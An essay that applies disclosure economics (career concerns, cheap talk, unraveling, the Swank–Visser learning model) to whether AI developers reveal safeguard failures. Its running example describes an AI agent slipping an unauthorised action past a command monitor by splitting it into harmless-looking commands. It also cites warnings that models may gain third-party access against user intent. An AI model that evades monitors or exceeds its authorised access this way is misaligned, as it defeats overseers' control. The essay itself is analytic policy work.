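# How reputation and market observation affect whether firms disclose failures

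## Failures, reputations and audiences

A firm, or someone inside it, often learns of a failure before outsiders do. Disclosing the failure would help other people make better decisions, but it may also lower their opinion of whoever discloses it. Economists treat this as a problem of communication under reputational concerns. Swank and Visser (2015), in *Learning from Others?*, model decision-makers who face a common problem and could learn from each other's experience if they were willing to share it. Their examples are physicians, law enforcers and the divisions of a company. Companies that build advanced AI systems face the same choice about disclosure when one of their safeguards fails.

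Suppose developer A has AI agents that write and run code. A relies on a monitor, a second model that reads each command before an agent runs it and blocks any that A has not authorised. In an internal test, A's engineers find that an agent can get an unauthorised action past the monitor by splitting it into several harmless-looking commands. Nobody outside A knows this. A competitor, B, has announced that it will put the same kind of monitor on its own agents next month.

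A knows how the monitor failed and roughly how often it failed in the test. A cannot be sure that B's version would fail too, since B's agents differ, but the risk is clearly higher than B supposes. B has the most to gain from hearing about the failure, because it could then delay, repair the design or pick another. B's customers would also gain, as would the owners of any outside system that B's agents might reach. Economists count all these effects in *welfare*, the total value of decisions to everyone affected, excluding gains and losses in reputation.

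Disclosing a failure benefits A mostly indirectly, while the drawbacks are plain. An attacker could use a published weakness before A had repaired it. B would learn from A's failure without having gone through it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists legal barriers to sharing too, including antitrust concerns, liability and contractual constraints. A's customers and investors may also conclude that A is not very good at building safeguards. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) expects developers to hold back stress-test results for this reason when the results point to weak safeguards. The same paper also gives a reason to disclose, since outside experts who learn how a safeguard works may find flaws that its developer missed.

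### Reputation and career concerns

A *failure* is a bad outcome of a project, method or safeguard that the firm learns of before outsiders do. A *safety incident* is an event in which an AI system causes harm, nearly causes it, or does something its developer did not authorise. The lapse of A's monitor is both a failure and a safety incident. The two terms only partly overlap, because outsiders sometimes learn of an incident before the firm does, and many failures involve no AI system.

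An agent's *reputation* is outsiders' current belief about the ability of that person or firm, which economists express as a probability. Outsiders think a firm with a reputation of 0.50 is as likely to be able as not. The *market* is the group of outsiders whose belief matters to the agent, such as employers for a manager, or investors, customers and sometimes a regulator for a firm. A market may see an agent's decisions, outcomes and statements, or only some of these. Swank and Visser's results depend on whether a market sees only its own agent's decision or the other agent's as well.

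*Career concerns* are the wish to raise that belief because future pay, business or funding depends on it. Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, gave the idea its standard form. A manager's output is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Nobody, including the manager, knows the talent exactly, and employers pay a wage equal to the output they expect. Good output raises the manager's future wage, so he works hard even without a contract that rewards performance. Employers allow for this effort when they judge talent, so a manager who slackened would look less talented than he is. The incentive is strongest early in a career, when employers know least. Holmström also studied investment decisions, which bear more directly on disclosure. A project's success or failure gives evidence of the manager's talent, so a risk-averse manager would rather invest in nothing, and will claim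 that no worthwhile project turned up. Holmström concluded that career concerns can help or harm the firm, depending on how well the manager's return on reputation matches the firm's financial return. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected errors in the mathematics of the effort model and found the results qualitatively unchanged.

Later models often simplify further. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat 2005) assumes that the agent's payoff is the observer's belief that the agent is able, and that neither of them knows whether he is. The second assumption is convenient because an agent who knew his own ability could signal it by making a bold choice. Firms presumably know something about their own competence. Prat reports that his main results hold when the agent has some such knowledge, though the pressure on him to conform is weaker.

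### Evidence and cheap talk

A can tell B about the monitor in two ways. It can hand over the recorded commands and a script that reproduces the lapse, or one of its managers can telephone a manager at B and say that the monitor is unreliable. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) divides most of the theory along this line, into *verifiable disclosure*, which is showing evidence that its holder can withhold but not fake, and *cheap talk*, which is making statements that nobody can check and that carry no direct penalty if false.

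Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use a job applicant called Sally to show that cheap talk can carry information. Her employer has a demanding job that suits an able person and an undemanding one that suits a less able person. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she tells the truth about her ability and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays better, so that Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim to be able in either case, and the claim becomes worthless. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed the case between these extremes, where the interests of speaker and listener partly agree. The speaker then reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and the ranges become broader as interests diverge.

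The telephone call to B works the same way. If A mainly wants B to avoid an accident, perhaps because an accident at B would bring suspicion on every developer, B can believe the warning. If A would also profit from a delay at B, A would give the warning whether or not the monitor had failed, so B has reason to discount it. With its own customers, A is tempted to reassure rather than warn. Every developer would like to tell its customers that its safeguards work, so they should give little weight to an unsupported assurance.

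Most real statements fall somewhere between proof and cheap talk. Kartik notes that audits may expose a false report, that falsification takes effort, and that people dislike lying. A company's account of an incident usually falls in this middle range, because outsiders cannot check it on the day but a log, a lawsuit or a former employee may contradict it later. Failures are also easier to prove than their absence. Firm A can prove that its monitor failed, but a firm whose monitor never failed would struggle to prove that, so outsiders who hear nothing must decide how to interpret the silence.

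### Who hears

Peer firms, regulators and the market use news of a failure differently. A peer firm needs technical detail so that it can change its own decisions. But peer firms are usually also competitors, and developers have been wary of promising to share much with them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that aims to inform government authorities when a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety, but only "may also consider" informing other organisations. The reviewers found both statements rather vague. The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 covered sharing information with companies and with governments in a single phrase. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores the two separately, and gives credit for sharing with companies only when the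 information goes beyond what is already public.

A regulator can compel a report, investigate it and punish the firm. It can also pass a warning to B without saying where it came from. What it can compel depends on how the law defines a reportable event. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The provision on deceptive behaviour by a model excludes behaviour that appears in a test designed to elicit it. A's engineers found their problem in a test, so a rule with such an exception might not cover it. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay.

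Investors and customers have little use for the technical detail and want to know how good A is. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, registered to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned in its filing that its models might act against a user's intent, for instance by gaining access to third-party systems, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A general warning like this does little harm to a developer's reputation, since any developer could truthfully give it. Admitting a particular failure could do more harm, and companies seem to do it rarely in documents written for investors. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with companies' securities disclosures. Eight companies had already disclosed the relevant type of risk in 54% of their incidents, and the other 137 had done so in 17%. The company itself reported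 the incident in only 33 cases, or 1.7%. That is weak evidence of concealment, because many incidents are too small to matter to a shareholder and a company may report them elsewhere.

A share price reflects too many other things to be a direct measure of reputation. Anthropic's shares opened at US$111.50 on 19 November 2026 and had fallen below their offer price of US$83 by 24 November. The Straits Times linked the fall to a wider technology selloff and to worries about valuations and data-centre costs (*Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*).

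Information given to one audience can also reach another. Prat notes that shareholders may prefer to keep some corporate information secret, even from themselves, because competitors would learn it too. If A's report to a regulator becomes public, the market also learns what A reported. Even when information doesn't pass between audiences, they may judge the same person on different grounds. In *Committees As Active Audiences* (Swank and Visser, 2018), committee members judge each other by how they deliberate, while the market sees only the committee's decision.

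### Who tells

So far, "A" has referred to a single actor, but an engineer found the flaw, a manager chose the monitor, and the company is responsible for both.

The engineer may have no stake in the monitor's reputation, and finding the flaw may even look like good work. Reporting it outside the company is riskier, because the engineer could lose the job or breach a duty of confidence. In 2024 current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter claiming a right to warn about advanced AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses the letter and sets out choices for protecting people who give such warnings, including whether they should report to the company's board or a government body and whether they may do so anonymously.

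A manager who chose the monitor would be admitting a mistake by disclosing that it failed. Swank and Visser open the 2013 version of their paper with an obstetrician's remark that doctors who change their practice on new evidence must accept that they harmed patients before, and that denial is "simpler, powerful, and comforting". A manager who had argued against the monitor would not share this reluctance to disclose, and a newly appointed manager wouldn't either, because they could report the failure as a predecessor's mistake.

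The company's interest differs from both. It can replace the manager and keep part of its reputation. It also bears legal liability that the manager may escape, and it gains if the whole industry avoids an accident that would frighten customers. But it can disclose only what its staff report to management, which is one reason to set up internal reporting channels. OpenAI was setting up such channels when it disclosed six safety incidents in September 2026 (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

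Sometimes a company and its staff address the public at the same time. IBTimes UK, in *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, relayed an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. In that report, staff at the two companies described unreleased models as too dangerous to release safely. Company spokespeople replied that new safety requirements could slow releases at OpenAI and that Anthropic might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Readers could not check either account, and both sides had something at stake.

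### What a failure does to a reputation

How much reputation A loses by admitting the failure depends on how much more often less able firms fail. Suppose that half of all firms are able. An able firm's project fails 20% of the time and a less able firm's fails 60% of the time. Outsiders know these rates but cannot tell which firms are able. Among 100 firms with one project each, the expected results are:

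| | Failures | Successes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able firms | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Less able firms | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| All firms | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Before any result is known, every firm has a reputation of 0.50. If outsiders learn that a firm's project failed, they know it is one of the 40 in the first column, of which 10 are able. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts the same count in symbols:

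P(able | failure) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25

P(able | success) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.40 / 0.60 ≈ 0.67

A known failure halves the firm's reputation, from 0.50 to 0.25, and a known success raises it to 0.67. The fall is larger than the rise because failures are less common than successes. Weighted by how often they occur, the two changes cancel, leaving the average reputation at 0.50 (0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.67). Holmström found the same balance in his investment model. A firm that cares only about its average reputation would therefore lose nothing by promising, before it knew the result, to publish whatever happened. Once it privately knows the project has failed, keeping the promise lowers its reputation by 0.25, provided that silence would have left it at 0.50.

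How far a failure lowers a firm's reputation also depends on how high it was before. A reputation of 0.90 falls only to 0.75 after the same failure, because outsiders have other reasons to think well of the firm. A reputation already at 0.25 falls to 0.10 after a second failure.

Now suppose that no amount of skill could have prevented the flaw in the monitor, so able and less able firms both fail 40% of the time. Of the 40 failures in 100 projects, 20 now belong to able firms, and a firm that admits one keeps its reputation of 0.50. For a given starting reputation, the effect of admitting a failure depends only on the ratio between the two failure rates, not on the amount of damage. Admitting a disaster that could have struck any firm therefore leaves reputation unchanged, while admitting a trivial slip that only a careless firm would make can harm it. Holmström's manager likewise prefers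 projects that can fail for reasons outside his control.

This protection depends on what outsiders believe. If A's customers wrongly think that a competent developer would have avoided the flaw, A's reputation falls anyway. They may also judge A by other details in the report, such as how long it took to notice the problem, since able firms may well be quicker. A also faces risks that do not depend on anyone's view of its ability. It may still be sued, and an attacker can still use the flaw until A repairs it.

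## What outsiders infer from silence

Hiding a failure protects a firm's reputation only if outsiders do not hold its silence against it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that outsiders can have good reason to assume the worst when a firm is silent, and that firms will disclose everything if they foresee this.

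### How disclosure unravels

Grossman's example is a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. He may say nothing, or something vague, but he may not lie. If he says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because if it held three apples he could have said "at least three" and charged more. If he says "at least six", they conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". Buyers will pay only for the smallest number consistent with what he says, so he may as well give the true number. The result holds even for a monopolist who will never see the buyer again, the case where Grossman expected the temptation to mislead to be greatest.

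The same reasoning can start with the best news and work down, a process called *unraveling*. Suppose developers test monitors like A's and find that they catch 95%, 85%, 70% or 50% of unauthorised actions, with each result equally common. If nobody published, customers would expect the average, 75%, so developers with 95% or 85% would gain by publishing. Customers would then expect 60% from a silent developer, the average of the two remaining results, so developers with 70% would publish as well. Only developers with 50% would stay silent, and customers could infer their result from that silence.

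Milgrom gave a more general proof. His salesman holds several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. Since the salesman could always show everything, he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of quality than the full data would. The buyer understands how he behaves, so her estimates are right on average. Estimates that are right on average and never too low cannot be too high either, so the salesman hides nothing that matters to her. Milgrom assumes that the buyer acts on relevant information, which excludes the case in which she has resolved to ignore every report and the salesman makes only empty ones.

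In the running example of 100 firms with one project each, firms with successes show them and rise to 0.67. The silent firms are then the 40 with failures, of which 10 are able, so silence gives a reputation of 0.25, the same as a confession. The argument rests on these assumptions:

- A firm with good news can prove it, and a firm with bad news cannot fake good news.
- Showing evidence costs nothing.
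- Outsiders know that the firm has evidence.
- Outsiders draw the right conclusion from silence, and the firm expects them to.
- The firm wants outsiders to think as well of it as possible, and disclosure affects it in no other way.
- One person decides whether to disclose.

The first assumption is doubtful for safeguards. If developers whose monitors held up cannot prove it, they cannot set themselves apart from A. Unraveling never starts, and silence leaves every developer at 0.50. Grossman offers a partial remedy for products whose quality is hard to describe but whose breakdowns are easy to observe. The seller can promise to compensate the buyer in full for a breakdown. A fully covered buyer need not care how reliable the product is, and she will suspect that any seller who offers less expects to profit at her expense. But the remedy assumes that the buyer cannot affect the chance of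 a breakdown, and an AI agent's customers often can, because they decide what it can access.

Outsiders may also lack the time to read everything. Milgrom considers a buyer who can absorb only a few of a salesman's many observations. The salesman shows her the most favourable ones, and she assumes the rest are no better than the worst of these. Similarly, if a developer has twenty test results and its customers will read only three, it can show the best three without deceiving anyone who reasons this way, although the customers never learn how bad the other seventeen are.

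### When outsiders cannot tell whether the firm knows

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, sought to explain why managers are reluctant to release information, such as annual earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's later earnings. He dropped the assumption that outsiders know the firm has evidence. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) do the same in *Disclosure and Choice*, where a manager has, with some probability, evidence that proves the outcome exactly, and otherwise has nothing to show. Outsiders who hear nothing therefore cannot tell whether the manager is hiding something or has nothing to report.

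Let q be the probability that a firm in the running example holds evidence about its project. Firms with evidence of success show it, and firms with evidence of failure stay silent. Two groups are then silent. A share 1 − q of all firms has no evidence, and half of these firms are able. A share 0.4q has evidence of failure, and the able firms in this group make up 0.1q of all firms. Dividing the able silent firms by all silent firms gives the reputation of a firm that says nothing:

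P(able | silence) = [0.5(1 − q) + 0.1q] / [(1 − q) + 0.4q]

| q | Silent firms per 100 | Able firms among them | Reputation after silence | Gain from hiding a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | 30 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 46 | 14 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 0.25 | 0 |

A firm gains less from hiding a failure as outsiders become surer that it knows how its project went. It still gains something at any q below 1, because the silent firms always include some with no evidence, which keeps the average above 0.25. Even a small doubt about whether the firm knows therefore stops firms from disclosing failures voluntarily, though they gain little by hiding them.

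When some firms hide failures, firms with no evidence lose reputation. At q = 0.5, 50 of every 100 firms have no evidence. Their reputation would be 0.50 if every firm were candid, but it falls to 0.43 because outsiders cannot distinguish them from the 20 firms hiding a failure. The 50 firms' combined loss, about 3.6, equals the combined gain of those 20. A firm that has investigated its project and found no clear answer therefore has a reason to want others to disclose.

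With more than two possible outcomes, managers disclose results above some threshold and withhold the rest. Grossman's apples can illustrate this if buyers are no longer sure that the seller has counted. Let every number from zero to 100 be equally likely, and let x be the number of apples that buyers expect in an unlabelled box. A seller who has counted fewer than x says nothing. Boxes that nobody has counted hold 50 apples on average and those with a concealed count hold x/2, so x must satisfy

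x = [50(1 − q) + (x/2)(qx/100)] / [(1 − q) + qx/100]

Suppose the quality of sellers' goods is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers can't tell whether a silent seller is hiding poor quality or doesn't know the quality. If half of sellers know their quality, those who know it is below about 41 stay silent. This cutoff falls to 24 if 90% of sellers know their quality and to 9 if 99% do. As more sellers know their quality, they hide a narrower range of it, and what they still hide is worse.

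The threshold also moves when outsiders learn something for themselves. Suppose half of sellers count their apples, and buyers discover that a poor harvest has left no box with more than 50. Buyers now expect about 21 in an unlabelled box, so a seller who had counted 30 and kept quiet gains by disclosing the count. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, concluded that a manager can be exposed as having withheld information if investors learn of bad news independently and he then produces information showing that it is less bad than they feared. A company that answers a leak with a detailed and fairly reassuring account also invites suspicion that it had been withholding information, unless it could have compiled the account after the leak.

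One firm's disclosure may have a similar effect on others. *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (Dye and Sridharan, 1995) describes how other banks made their own announcements after Citibank reported the level of default on its Third World loans. Waste management companies also followed Chambers Development in writing off the costs of their waste disposal arrangements. Dye and Sridharan interpret these announcements as attempts to influence investors rather than customers or competitors. One possible explanation under the formula is that once Citibank had counted its bad loans, investors had reason to think other banks had counted theirs, which would raise q and lower the reward for silence.

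The option to stay silent can also distort a manager's earlier decisions. In an example from Ben-Porath and colleagues, a manager chooses between a safe project worth 4 and a gamble that yields 0 or 6 with equal chance, averaging 3. He cares about how observers value the project, and they cannot see which one he chose. If they expect the safe project, he does better by switching to the gamble, because he can show a 6 and keep quiet about a 0. Observers anticipate this, so when he has evidence no more than half the time, they expect the gamble, he takes it, and his average payoff is 3 instead of 4. A rival who can reveal the manager's failures weakens this temptation, but a rival with better access to evidence than the manager makes him too cautious. A manager may also prefer not to look for evidence at all, which is another way to hide a failure.

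### Costs, lawsuits and vetoes

A firm can lose something by proving a success. To convince customers that its monitor works, for example, a developer might have to reveal how it works. Let c be this loss, measured in the same units as reputation, and suppose outsiders are certain that every firm has evidence. If they expect successful firms to publish, a silent firm has a reputation of 0.25, and a successful firm gains 0.42 by publishing, before subtracting c. If they expect nobody to publish, a silent firm has a reputation of 0.50, and a successful firm gains only 0.17. When c is between 0.17 and 0.42, successful firms therefore publish if outsiders expect them to and stay silent if outsiders expect silence. In an industry where publishing test results is unusual, outsiders may then be unable to tell firms with failures from firms with successes, even though everyone knows that all of them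 have run the tests.

Hiding a failure is risky too, because someone else may reveal it. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) cites GlaxoSmithKline, which agreed in 2012 to plead guilty and pay US$3 billion for withholding information about the heart risks of its diabetes drug Avandia. Four employees had told the US government about two internal studies the company had concealed. Toyota paid US$1.2 billion to settle a criminal investigation into its handling of unintended acceleration in its cars.

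An expected penalty for hiding failures can lead some firms to confess, which makes silence look better to outsiders. With q = 0.5 again, consider a case where a firm that hides a failure expects a penalty equivalent to 0.20 in units of reputation. If all failing firms hid, silence would be worth 0.43 and hiding would gain only 0.18, less than the penalty, so some would prefer to confess. If they all confessed, only firms without evidence would be silent, so silence would be worth 0.50 and hiding would gain 0.25, more than the penalty. The gain from hiding equals the penalty when about five in eight failing firms hide, which makes silence worth 0.45. In this example, a penalty below 0.18 would deter nobody, and one above 0.25 would deter everyone.

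Marinovic and Varas study a richer version in which a firm's value switches between high and low over time and only its manager sees the changes. Proving good news is costly. While the value is low, public news may reveal it at any moment and lead to a lawsuit if the manager has kept quiet. A manager with bad news does not always disclose it. If he did, investors would take silence as a sign of good health, and a troubled firm could pass as healthy by staying silent. When the share price falls to a certain level, the manager discloses with some probability, and the price stays at that level until he does. Litigation risk also reduces the disclosure of good news, because a healthy firm that is only moderately undervalued can save the cost of proving its health and rely on its silence to reassure investors. Investors may therefore be better informed even though firms disclose less.

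In Marinovic and Varas's model, a whistle-blower must spend effort to investigate and expose concealment. Some concealment remains however large the penalty, because if no firm concealed anything, investigating would not be worth the effort, and firms could then conceal safely. The whistle-blower concentrates on firms with poor past results that have been silent for a long time.

Most firms decide collectively what to disclose. In *Disclosure and Incentives in Teams*, Onuchic and Ramos (2023) consider a team whose joint result may reflect well on some members and badly on others. If any member can disclose the result alone, it always comes out. If every member can veto disclosure, some results may stay hidden even though outsiders know the team has them, because outsiders cannot tell which member vetoed disclosure to avoid looking bad.

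The effect can be large. Suppose A's safety report would cover the work of two managers, one who chose the monitor and one who designed the test, and that each manager's part fails or succeeds independently at the same rates as a project in the running example. Both must agree before A publishes. Both parts succeed 36% of the time, and A publishes. In the other 64% of cases at least one manager blocks the report. The manager who chose the monitor failed in 40 of those 64 cases and succeeded in the other 24, so her reputation after silence is

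(40/64) × 0.25 + (24/64) × 0.67 ≈ 0.41

Disclosing the failure would have left her reputation at 0.25. Her veto protects her as much as silence would if she had acted alone and outsiders thought there was only a 0.6 chance that she had evidence. It also hurts a colleague whose part succeeded, whose reputation is 0.41 instead of the 0.67 it would have been if the results had been published.

Onuchic and Ramos find that full disclosure remains possible under a rule that allows vetoes if outsiders hold very harsh beliefs about every silent member. They consider these beliefs plausible only when disclosing takes no more agreement than concealing. A rule that lets half of the members or fewer force disclosure meets that condition, but requiring the legal, security and communications departments all to approve a report does not. In their model, requiring consensus has the benefit of giving members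 who want their own good results disclosed a reason to help colleagues who might otherwise block them. When a member's effort mainly improves colleagues' results, partial concealment can lead everyone to work harder.

### Evidence that firms and experimental subjects withhold

Outsiders cannot easily observe what firms keep to themselves, so researchers try to infer it from share prices. In *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009) examined how prices reacted to dividend changes and managers' earnings forecasts. If managers release good news promptly but delay bad news, bad announcements should contain more new information than good ones and move prices more. Prices did fall more on bad announcements than they rose on good ones, and the researchers concluded that managers on average delay bad news. However, prices would show the same asymmetry if bad events were simply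 larger than good ones, and the study cannot show what any particular manager knew or when.

Outsiders sometimes discover a cyber-attack that the victim had not disclosed. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, compared such cases with attacks that firms had disclosed themselves. Share values fell by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders discovered a withheld attack, and by about 0.7% for a disclosed one. They interpret the gap as a sign that managers disclose mild attacks and withhold those above a threshold of severity, as Dye's approach predicts. They estimate from the two price reactions that managers disclose once investors already put the chance of an attack at about 40%.

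Part of the 3.6% presumably reflects the severity of the attacks, and part may reflect anger at the cover-up or fear of lawsuits, so the figure does not isolate the effect of concealment. It also excludes the attacks that managers hid most successfully, those that outsiders never discovered.

Laboratory experiments let researchers see exactly what participants withhold. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) gave a sender a secret whole number from 1 to 5, which the sender could show truthfully or withhold. A receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. Showing the number was free, the sender alone decided whether to show it, and the receiver knew that the sender had seen it. Unraveling should therefore have led senders to reveal every number except perhaps 1. Senders showed high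 numbers but often withheld low ones, and receivers who were shown no number guessed too high. Receivers became more sceptical when they learned the true number after each round.

The experiment tests only the assumption that outsiders interpret silence correctly, because its design ensured that the other assumptions held. In the running example at q = 0.9, rational customers would lower a silent firm's reputation to 0.30, and the firm would gain 0.05 by hiding a failure. If customers ignored the silence, its reputation would stay at 0.50 and it would gain 0.25. Professional investors may well be harder to fool than the participants, but the feedback that made receivers more sceptical is scarce in real markets, where outsiders may never find out what a silent firm knew.

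### Do people see anything worth telling?

All these models assume that the person who keeps quiet understands the value of the information. In *Hidden failures* (2020), Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach proposed that people often keep failures to themselves because they do not realise that anyone could learn from them. The paper's five studies had 1,238 participants in 11 samples, and several were designed to reduce or remove any threat to the participant's image.

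The simplest experiment was a game with three closed boxes, one that cost the player 1 cent and two that paid 20 and 80 cents. Participants found out where the 1-cent loss and the 20-cent win were, and could reveal one of these locations to the next player. Revealing the loss is more useful because the next player can avoid that box and win 50 cents on average. A player who knows only where the 20 cents are can take them or gamble on the other two boxes for an average of 39.5 cents. Yet 41% of the 98 participants revealed the 20-cent box. They had little image to protect, because choosing a losing box in a lottery does not reflect ability.

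Other versions tested further motives. When participants read that the next player could later help them, 44% still revealed the 20-cent box, so a wish to sabotage the next player is an unlikely cause. In another version, participants chose a clue for their own use before playing, so they had nobody to impress, and 32% asked for the 20-cent box. Inattention explains little of this, since 43 of 45 participants chose correctly when the alternative to the losing box was the 80-cent one. Still, most participants in the three-box games chose the more useful clue. The only two games in which a majority revealed the win (60% and 64%) had four boxes, and in those games that clue also offered the next player a small gain without risk. Some of those participants may have been cautious on the next player's behalf rather than mistaken.

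A quiz separated the two explanations more directly. Participants guessed the meanings of symbols from an invented script, choosing between two answers to each question. On one set of questions they learned that all their answers were wrong, which meant the other answers were right. On the other set they learned nothing. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach asked 98 college students which set they could usefully tell others about, and 70% chose the one they had learned nothing about. In a repeat with 96 new participants, some read a note explaining that they could work out the right answers from their errors. The share willing to pass on the failed set was 28% without the note and 76% with it. If embarrassment had been the main obstacle, the note should have made little difference, because participants' score on that set was zero either way. But the note may also have made the set less embarrassing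 to share, by turning a record of errors into a list of correct answers.

The studies of working life are less conclusive. Of 57 schoolteachers who wrote about a recent success and a recent failure, 68% chose the success when asked which to share anonymously with teachers at other schools. Their successes may have held better lessons. In a survey of 200 workers about concentrating at work, those who recalled a failure were more reluctant to share it than those who recalled a success (4.43 versus 3.50 on a seven-point scale). They also thought they had learned less from it and felt worse about themselves. When both feelings were included in one statistical model, the sense of having learned less accounted for 0.74 points of the difference and feeling worse about themselves for 0.21. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach then asked another 200 workers whether they would want a reminder of the experience,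 and those who recalled a failure were again more reluctant. They take this as evidence against concern for one's image as the explanation, but people may also avoid memories that make them feel bad.

No participant risked a job, a customer or a lawsuit by sharing a failure. The experiments therefore show that people can withhold useful failures without any reputational motive, but not how much that motive adds when it is present. The cyber-attack evidence suggests that reputation does matter for firms, because managers appear to have withheld the severe attacks, whose lessons should be the easiest to see. Inside a company, overlooking a lesson and worrying about reputation can both contribute to silence about the same failure. An engineer at A might never realize that B could learn from the broken monitor, and a manager who does realize it might still prefer to keep quiet.

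## Two firms that could learn from each other

In the disclosure models of Grossman, Milgrom and Dye, a firm with news communicates with the market. When a firm instead warns a peer, the peer will act on the warning, and the market may later see what the peer did. Swank and Visser built their model around this difference. In it, firms communicate with each other through cheap talk, and markets see what firms do but not how well it works.

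Swank and Visser (2010) circulated a first version of *Decision Making and Learning in a Globalizing World* in March 2010 and had given the paper its present title by May. They set out the formulas and proofs in full in their April 2013 draft, and report the same main results in the abstract they published in 2015. The May 2010 draft has the same structure, but they claim less in it on several points.

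### The model

Two firms, A and B, face the same problem in each of two periods, and each must use one of two methods, Y or Z. A method's value lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for both firms in both periods, so whatever A learns about Y also holds for B. Before anyone has tried them, the two methods have the same distribution of possible values, with an average of μ. A failure is a method that turns out to have a low value.

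Each firm is able with probability π, and nobody, including the firms themselves, knows which firms are able. Each firm first receives a private hint about which method is better. An able firm's hint is always right, while a less able firm's hint is right half the time. Each firm uses the method its hint favors for one period and privately learns that method's value. It can see which method the other firm used, but not how well it worked. Two developers that had each run a different kind of monitor for a year would be in this position.

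Each firm then sends a message that nobody can verify about the value of its method. Finally, either each firm chooses its own method for the second period, or a centre, such as a company's headquarters or a health authority, chooses for both.

In each period a firm's payoff is

x + λ × P(able | what the market has seen)

where x is the value of the method it uses and λ is the weight it puts on reputation. With λ = 0.5, a rise in reputation from 0.4 to 0.6 is worth as much to a firm as a method worth 0.1 more. B's results do not enter A's payoff. The centre has no reputation at stake and wants the two second-period values to add up to as much as possible.

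The market never sees the value of a method. Swank and Visser defend this assumption by pointing to medicine, where a conversation with a foreign colleague is often enough to show that practices differ between countries, but finding out which practice is better is much harder. A *local market* sees only its own firm's choices in the two periods, while a *global market* also sees the other firm's choices.

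Able firms tend to agree, so a global market learns something as soon as it can compare the first-period choices. With π = 0.5, 200 pairs of firms would divide like this:

| | Same method | Different methods |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms able | 50 | 0 |
| One firm able | 50 | 50 |
| Neither firm able | 25 | 25 |
| All pairs | 125 | 75 |

Firm A is able in 75 of the 125 pairs that chose the same method, so agreement raises its reputation from 0.50 to 0.60. It is able in only 25 of the 75 pairs that chose differently, so disagreement lowers its reputation to 0.33. In general, its reputation becomes π(1 + π)/(1 + π²) after agreement and π/(1 + π) after disagreement.

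Reputation is at stake in the second period only because firms followed their hints in the first. If they had chosen at random, no one could infer their ability from their choices. But then each firm would do better by following its hint, since that would raise the expected value of its method without hurting its reputation.

Swank and Visser measure welfare by the expected value of the method a firm uses in the second period. They express it as a share of the possible gain from learning. The share is 0% if firms always stick with their first choice and 100% if they always end up with the better method.

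### A firm that hears nothing

Suppose first that A does not know about B, so it can learn only from its own experience. A can also infer something about Z from its result with Y. A good result suggests that A is able, in which case Z is worse than Y. A very bad result suggests that A was only guessing, in which case Z is probably about average.

A keeps Y if its value is at or above some threshold t. Let F be the chance that a method is worth less than t. A local market then gives A these reputations:

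P(able | A keeps Y) = π(1 + F)/(1 + πF)

P(able | A switches to Z) = πF/(πF + 1 − π)

Keeping Y always looks better, because able firms are more likely to have started with a good method. A therefore sets its threshold where the reputation it would lose by switching, multiplied by λ, equals the value it expects to gain:

λ × [P(able | keeps) − P(able | switches)] = E[Z | A's hint and t] − t

where E[Z | …] is the value A expects from Z, given its hint and a result of exactly t with Y. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and π = 0.5, a firm with no interest in reputation would drop any method worth less than 0.37. With λ = 0.5 the threshold falls to 0.20. A firm at that threshold keeps a method worth 0.20 although it expects 0.39 from the other one, because switching would leave it with a reputation of 0.16 instead of 0.54. Once λ reaches μ/π, which is 1 in this example, the firm never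 switches.

### Local markets: honest reports, stubborn decisions

Suppose the firms can talk, and each market sees only its own firm. A has nothing to gain by misleading B, because A's market does not see what B does in the second period and B's choice does not affect A's method. B can therefore believe A if it reports that Y failed.

A has nothing to gain from being honest either. Swank and Visser resolve this indifference by assuming that firms dislike lying at least slightly. In their 2010 draft, they did not assume this and claimed only that honesty was one possible equilibrium. But someone in A's position might instead prefer to lie. A doctor who knows that a colleague clings to old treatments might exaggerate the merits of a new one for the sake of the colleague's patients. Swank and Visser suggest testing in the laboratory whether people would do so.

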